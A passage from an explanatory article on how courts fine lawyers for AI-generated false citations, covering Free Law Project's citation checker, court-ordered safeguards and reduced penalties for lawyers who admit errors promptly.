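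Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers a cheaper safeguard, a free service that software can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. If running it took two minutes of the lawyer's time, worth $10, the expected fine alone could justify it. But the service can't check whether a real case supports the argument. Modest fines may therefore lead lawyers to check that a case exists but not to read it. The shift toward false quotations fits that explanation, though better models could also have caused it.

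Courts sometimes order firms to adopt safeguards. In May 2026 a federal court in Maine required a firm to adopt procedures and certify them, according to Charlotin's database. Such orders come after an error, however. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that these errors persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses that applied to everyone.

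The size of the penalty also depends on what the lawyer does after the error. In one of Vaquill's examples, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Delaware, a judge found three lawyers at fault for the same brief but fined only two of them $3,000. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly, before a judge relies on them. It also slightly lowers the expected fine for a lawyer who skips the check and plans to apologise if anyone notices.
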